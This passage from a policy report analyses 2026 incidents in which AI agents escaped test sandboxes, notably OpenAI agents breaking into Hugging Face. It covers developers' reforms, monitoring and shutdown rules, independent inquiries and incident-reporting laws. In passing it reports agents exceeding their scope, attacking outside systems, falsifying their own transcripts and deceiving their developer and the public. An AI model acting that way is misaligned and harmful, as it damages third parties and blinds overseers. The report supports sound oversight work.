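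However, the July agents had advantages that few attackers could match. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) stresses that the researchers had deliberately switched off the models' guardrails. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the actions that Hugging Face recorded failed. Woodward thinks the agents were unusually able to combine flaws and keep going, but used no wholly new method of hacking. The later hostile attacks fit his view fairly well. In Switzerland, agents got in through guessable passwords and known flaws, and no agency has described a hostile operation with close to 700 cooperating agents.

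Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, told Axios that boards should be able to say whether their company can spot an AI operating in its network and shut it down fast. Hugging Face did both within about two days, which was soon enough to limit the theft but not to avoid an extensive rebuild.

All three readings of July can be right, because containment, propensity and capability could all have contributed to the same break-in, but they lead to different expectations. If the main problem was poor containment, unintended break-ins should become rare once developers seal off their test environments. If it was the models' propensity, such break-ins should also appear in ordinary use, where agents need to be online. If July marked a turning point in capability, hostile groups should soon start breaking in through unknown flaws instead of old passwords.

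The public evidence so far favours the containment reading, since the best-documented unintended break-ins happened in tests. But developers have also looked hardest at tests. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered tests, training and similar internal records. A comparable search of customers' sessions would be much better evidence about propensity in ordinary use, though it would raise privacy questions.

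## What developers and governments changed

OpenAI and Anthropic began sealing off their tests within days of learning what their agents had done, which they could do without waiting for a law. By the end of August 2026, each had published a long list of reforms, some complete and others only planned. Governments moved more slowly. Existing reporting laws arguably did not cover the July break-in, and the US bill most closely associated with it was still in committee in late November.

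### OpenAI's four areas of reform

OpenAI divides its reforms into security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In its technical report, it lists most of them under "Changes made", but often writes that it "is developing" a measure or "will" take it. The table separates the reforms OpenAI described as in force by 26 August from the rest.

| Area | In force | Unfinished or planned |
|---|---|---|
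| Security | Strictest rules for Astra and all hacking-related work | Moving paused work to the new environments; automated testing of the defences |
| Monitoring | Required when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests | Covering all work with tools; automatic shutdown |
| Alignment | Existing methods applied at more stages of training | Teaching agents to stop safely when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions |
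| Incident response | Staff on call at all hours for the most serious alerts | Levels of severity, and clear rules on who can stop or restart a run |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the most expensive steps. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. These expenses suggest that publicity was not the company's only motive, since cheaper steps could have served that purpose.

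There were reasons for these steps besides the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level of attack ability, and its safety framework already required extra safeguards for such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

One reform addresses the kind of failure that occurred on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June alert was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if it had covered that alert. But it covers alerts from the systems that read models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool.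 OpenAI plans a wider protocol that would include security signals, but had not finished it as of August.

The rule also depends on people correctly identifying false positives. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Anthropic's pause and its rules for testers

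Anthropic paused its own and outside partners' cyber tests of unreleased models, and had resumed both by 31 August. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had restarted by the end of August, but some tasks were still awaiting manual review.

During the pause, Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to hacking. It found no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox to reach outside resources. It found several setup mistakes that models had taken advantage of, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

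Anthropic also wrote rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should seal the environment by default, check the seal before each evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. They should monitor the run live and end it if the agent leaves its scope. They should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

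These rules match the causes of the incidents well, since false information about the internet and impossible tasks both contributed. The replays Anthropic published nine days later support the rule about wording. But they also showed that reminders of the scope become less effective as a run goes on, and the August rules don't call for repeating the reminders.

The gap was larger outside testing. Some partners can use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for their own work, and Anthropic was still developing rules for these partners on 31 August. Mythos 5 had taken the most unsanctioned actions of any model in AISI's tests.

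Much of the security work in Anthropic's announcement also dates from before the incidents. In April the company began an effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says this effort left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The April work shows the company took security seriously, but it shouldn't count as a response to the July incidents.

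### Safety frameworks and risk reports

In a safety framework, a developer states which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a reform written into a framework is harder to abandon than one that appears only in a blog post.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered danger inside the company by requiring safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI had not classed the research model that broke into Hugging Face as Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that label, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. The Critical threshold refers to attacks on many well-protected systems, so a model can break into one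 company without meeting it.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", and said the new version would unite its safeguards across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published that version by early December. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement starts at a much lower level of ability, that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and adding it to the framework would close part of the gap.

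Strengthening OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might not change the company's legal commitments. The company says this framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and it could leave that document unchanged.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, about three weeks before the company's first disclosure. After the disclosure, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. The commentary identifies hacking as the main cause of the changes in the report, but hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own. No level of attack ability would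 therefore trigger a response under the policy by itself. However, a threshold for ability would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the models used basic methods.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a framework that the company appears to have last revised on 17 April 2026, also before the summer's disclosures. That revision added a tier of "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

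### Who investigates, and on whose terms

METR argues that a developer's own account of an incident is not enough. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log every serious case of agents acting against the intentions of their developers or users, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. In May, METR had published a report on 44 such cases, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and information.

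METR argues that a fix may fail if nobody knows what caused the behaviour. Investigators can learn from transcripts what the agents did. To learn why, METR says, they also need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of that data and see whether the behaviour disappears. All this could take weeks or months.

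The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of that, since Wijk and colleagues could neither run the main model nor examine its training. The original plan allowed only two days on site, but OpenAI was willing to provide more evidence within the limits it had set. It invited the investigators back twice, first to answer their questions and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

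Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* had some independence from OpenAI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version goes too far in arguing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" on the grounds that OpenAI could remove material from it and refuse future access to investigators who displeased it. The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, and OpenAI published an account closer to theirs on the same day. They also disclosed one of OpenAI's restrictions, which allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, although they had quoted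 it more than 100 times in a private one.

The objection applies much more strongly to the scope. If a company can exclude its training from the questions, it doesn't need to remove an embarrassing answer about training later. METR accepts that a narrow first inquiry can establish basic facts quickly, and this one did. But it could not test OpenAI's explanation of the cause, and METR wanted outside investigators mainly to do that.

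Air accident investigations offer an alternative. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can compel companies to provide evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise under the board's direction. No comparable body exists for AI incidents, so outside investigators depend on an invitation.

### Would the July break-in have to be reported?

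The research model's attack on Hugging Face is a useful test case for reporting laws because it involved an unreleased model, happened during a test and caused no physical injuries.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does the case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under the code | Probably not |
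| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Arguably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Arguably not; the law takes effect in January 2027 |

The two state laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply it to the July break-in. Three of its four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury, so they don't apply. The fourth has three conditions:

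1. The model used deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They are unsure whether the first was met and consider the third the hardest to satisfy.

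The case for reporting has become stronger since they wrote in July. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found are evidence of deception, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about the possible loss of control over AI. A regulator could now reasonably argue for all three conditions.

But this evidence appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, while California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Arnold and Llerena make the same criticism more generally, arguing that a developer may have to investigate to find out whether it must report, even though a report is meant to prompt an investigation.

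Anthropic's incidents would be less likely to qualify. Its models attacked outsiders, but there is little sign that they deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 deceived members of the public, but that would not satisfy the definition unless it led to one of the listed harms.

The European code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a broader category of incidents to report, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The July break-in would fit that description. However, the Act has a narrower reach, because it excludes models that a company is using for research and development before placing them on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test sealed.

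GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was a commercial product. If it was on the European market in July, OpenAI probably had to report its part in the attack. Only a small minority of the agents ran on it. The rest ran on the research model, and OpenAI may not have had to report their actions.

Even a legally required report might have provided little information, because existing laws demand hardly more than the date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They propose that developers report whatever would most change the public's or government's understanding of the risk, including surprising behaviour by unreleased models. A company could send a brief notice at first and the details once it had contained the incident. They also warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report, a company can avoid that duty by assessing risks less carefully, unless the law sets minimum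 standards for assessments.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop or shut down their systems, and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

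The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would probably not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as requiring a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out of that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which could still describe what OpenAI was doing. The bill also does not cover the research model, because OpenAI did not offer it to anyone else.

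The timing explains the mismatch. DeepLearning.AI, the publisher of *The Batch*, notes in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The break-in helped the sponsors make their case, but it came too late to shape that draft.

The bill could also miss the newest models. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released in 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025 and would be exempt in its first year. This would not happen if the term covers a whole product line. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could settle the question in those updates.

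A power to order a shutdown would have helped little in July. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, but its staff decided not to in June, and in July they didn't know that their agents were attacking another company. The department would have known even less. A less prominent provision, which would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model and its records, might have been more useful because later investigators would need them.

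By late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. That might prevent states from broadening the definition that Arnold and Llerena criticise. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline that would keep more protective state laws, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

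### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but not TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, then created a national reporting system for near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

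Aviation incident reporting works because a pilot benefits from reporting, the organisation that receives the report can't punish anyone, and many other crews fly the same routes in similar aircraft. The regulator can also turn a repeated complaint into a new rule. Pilots can report an incident that hurt nobody, whereas most incident categories in the American state AI laws require harm.

In May and June, some OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions, which put the company in a position like United's. The warning didn't even reach all the relevant leaders inside OpenAI. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI went public in July. If OpenAI had shared what it knew in May, Anthropic might have started looking about two months earlier. Sharing doesn't guarantee that others will avoid incidents, though. AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's public announcement.

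AI developers lack most of the conditions that make aviation's incident-reporting system work. A company that reports an incident gets no waiver of penalties in return, and OpenAI's disclosure led Schneier to ask why the government had not charged the company with a crime. Under the state laws, reports go to governments that can also penalise the company. METR is the nearest thing to a neutral collector, but it depends on companies to give it access.

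Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies test models at this scale, and rivals could often guess which one had reported a large incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. That could work for common, minor failures, such as an agent probing its sandbox, but it would have done little to disguise an attack by 700 agents.

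Another difference is that pilots can't rewrite the data on a flight recorder, while OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. But a developer can replay a model's decisions, as Anthropic did after its incidents, and no airline can do that with a crew. Investigators could therefore learn more from a single AI near miss than from most near misses in the air, provided that the developer preserves the model and gives them access to it.
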